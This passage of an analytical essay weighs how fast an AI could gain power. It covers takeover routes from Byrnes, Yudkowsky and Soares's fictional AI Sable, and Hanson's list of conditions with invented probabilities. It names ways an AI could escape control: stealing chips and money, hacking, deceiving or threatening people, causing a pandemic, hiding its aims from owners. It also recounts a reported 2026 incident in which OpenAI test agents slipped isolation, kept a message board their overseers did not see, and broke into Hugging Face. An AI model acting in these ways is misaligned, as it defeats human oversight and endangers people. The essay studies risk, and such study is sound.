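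An AI could also make many copies of itself. Copies of one mind might all have the same aims, which would let them work together without the contracts and supervision that companies need. Each copy needs hardware, though. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, but other people own them, so the project would have to buy or rent chips, or the AI would have to steal them. Even a million copies might need a long time to outdo what billions of people have learned. One of Byrnes's readers compared the copies to a few modern humans living among chimpanzees, saying the humans could not quickly build a modern society.

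Molecular manufacturing matters so much in Yudkowsky's scenario because it could free an AI from its dependence on other people's factories. The scenario starts with proteins ordered from a laboratory, so the laboratory would have to fill the order and the design would have to work. A reader recalled that attempts to build structures atom by atom had been stuck since the 1990s at error rates above 80 per cent per atom. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves from common materials, but not how fast anyone could design a new kind. Another reader thought designing one would take at least a year of real experiments, much longer than the weeks in a typical foom.

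The fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) relies much more on people. The book presents it as one possible path, not a forecast. A leading company, not a basement team, builds an AI called Sable, which hides its aims and gets a copy of itself onto computers the company doesn't control. Sable raises money and hires or deceives people to work for it. It then causes a pandemic, and people give AI more and more computing power and work because they need its help to find treatments. Sable doesn't have the technology to manage without people until later. This path depends on less unproven science, but it takes longer and gives people more chances to interfere.

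Byrnes also thinks that an AI could take over without exotic technology. He suggests that it could earn or steal money, break into computers around the world, and get people to do things for it by paying, tricking or threatening them. A reader argued that a takeover would wreck the industry the AI depended on, and that the power grid would fail within days. Byrnes replied that the AI might survive by starting with one chip, an off-grid solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Students have already built robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal. Solar panels and chips can last for decades, so the AI would have plenty of time to collect parts and build more robots. The reader accepted that the AI could rebuild industry this way, though slowly and painfully.

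For the period when people still run everything, Byrnes pointed to Stalin, who gained control of Russia with ordinary human intelligence. The reader answered that Stalin already held a powerful office, waited years for his chance and took over an organisation that others had built.

An AI might therefore gain great ability in weeks but still need years to gain control. The routes that use only computers are fast but don't directly provide factories or armies. To control those, the AI needs either people's cooperation or technology that nobody has built yet.

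### Hanson's list of conditions

Hanson answers scenarios like this by listing what they assume. In a more recent essay on fears about AI, he describes one in which a self-improving AI destroys humanity. For this to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

- A project finds a way to improve AI that is far faster than any earlier method and keeps working over many orders of magnitude.
- The method improves the AI's ability at a very wide range of tasks.
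- The project keeps the advance secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent that acts generally to achieve its goals, and does not remain a tool that others control.
- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners do not notice, although they test and monitor it heavily.

Hanson says that very large advances, very broad advances and advances kept secret for a long time are each quite rare, and that advances with all three features are rarer still. He also sees no clear reason why capable AIs should become agents or change their goals. He puts the chance of the whole scenario at well under 1 per cent.

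A reader objected that the conditions are not independent, because an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress. The conditions are even more strongly linked in Byrnes's scenario. If a simple core method lets an AI learn anything, discovering that method would be both a large and a broad advance. A brain-like AI might also be an agent from the start, as people are.

The invented figures below show how much such links can matter. Each figure in the last column is for the case where all the conditions above it are true.

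| Condition | Chance on its own | Chance if the earlier conditions are true |
|---|---|---|
| Large advance | 10% | 10% |
| Broad advance | 20% | 60% |
| Secret | 20% | 50% |
| AI becomes an agent | 50% | 80% |
| Goals change | 30% | 50% |
| Owners do not notice | 20% | 50% |

If the conditions are independent, we can multiply the figures in each column. The middle column gives 0.012 per cent, or about one in 8,300, and the last column gives 0.6 per cent, which is 50 times as high.

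The conditions can also affect one another in ways that lower the result. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups could afford to train such an AI, and that the researchers most likely to discover it publish their work openly. If this cut the chance of secrecy from 50 to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 0.06 per cent. But if the foom took only a few weeks, the team would not need to keep a secret for long. It could publish its early work and still win if it hid only the last few steps, provided no rival was already taking them too.

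However the conditions depend on one another, the whole scenario can't be more likely than the least likely of them. With these figures, its probability is at most 10 per cent, the chance of a large advance. Someone who thinks that a simple core of intelligence probably exists, and that researchers will find it, would put that chance much higher.

Hanson's estimate also covers only part of the foom scenario. Owners who wanted power for themselves could use an obedient AI to dominate the world. The AI's goals would not have to change, and the owners would know what was happening. This case does not require the last two conditions, and without them the total in the last column is 2.4 per cent. Even an AI that turned against its owners would not have to change its goals if, as Byrnes expects, it had the wrong ones from the beginning.

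### Would the owners notice?

Hanson has complained that his critics cite the AI's superintelligence to explain why its owners don't notice its early growth, even though it isn't superintelligent at that stage. This is fair, but people can also miss warning signs for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

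OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The security team rebuilt it and unknowingly wiped the agents' message board, but the leaders of that response didn't realise how important the messages were, and the tests resumed. The agents soon set up a new board and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its own agents to the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found this out when it asked for stolen credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

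Some of the owners therefore noticed about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August, when it knew what to look for, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But in July, its existing monitors weren't running on these tests. This counts against Hanson's assumption that owners would monitor a powerful AI heavily. However, he was thinking of very profitable products, and the main model involved was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release. In later tests, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

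Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed signs in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

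Judging by this incident, copies of one model can evidently cooperate without permission, but they don't automatically share one set of aims. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately but shared a message board. By OpenAI's account, they divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. They also got in one another's way, some refused to take part, and a few acted to stop others from moving private data. The incident was not a small foom, since the agents were trying to pass a test and neither report describes them redesigning themselves.

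Byrnes's small team would also be testing an unreleased system, probably with less monitoring than OpenAI had and no security department. A warning might reach the right person sooner in a group of ten than in a large company. But if the final training run took only two or three weeks, the team would have to understand the warning much faster than OpenAI did.
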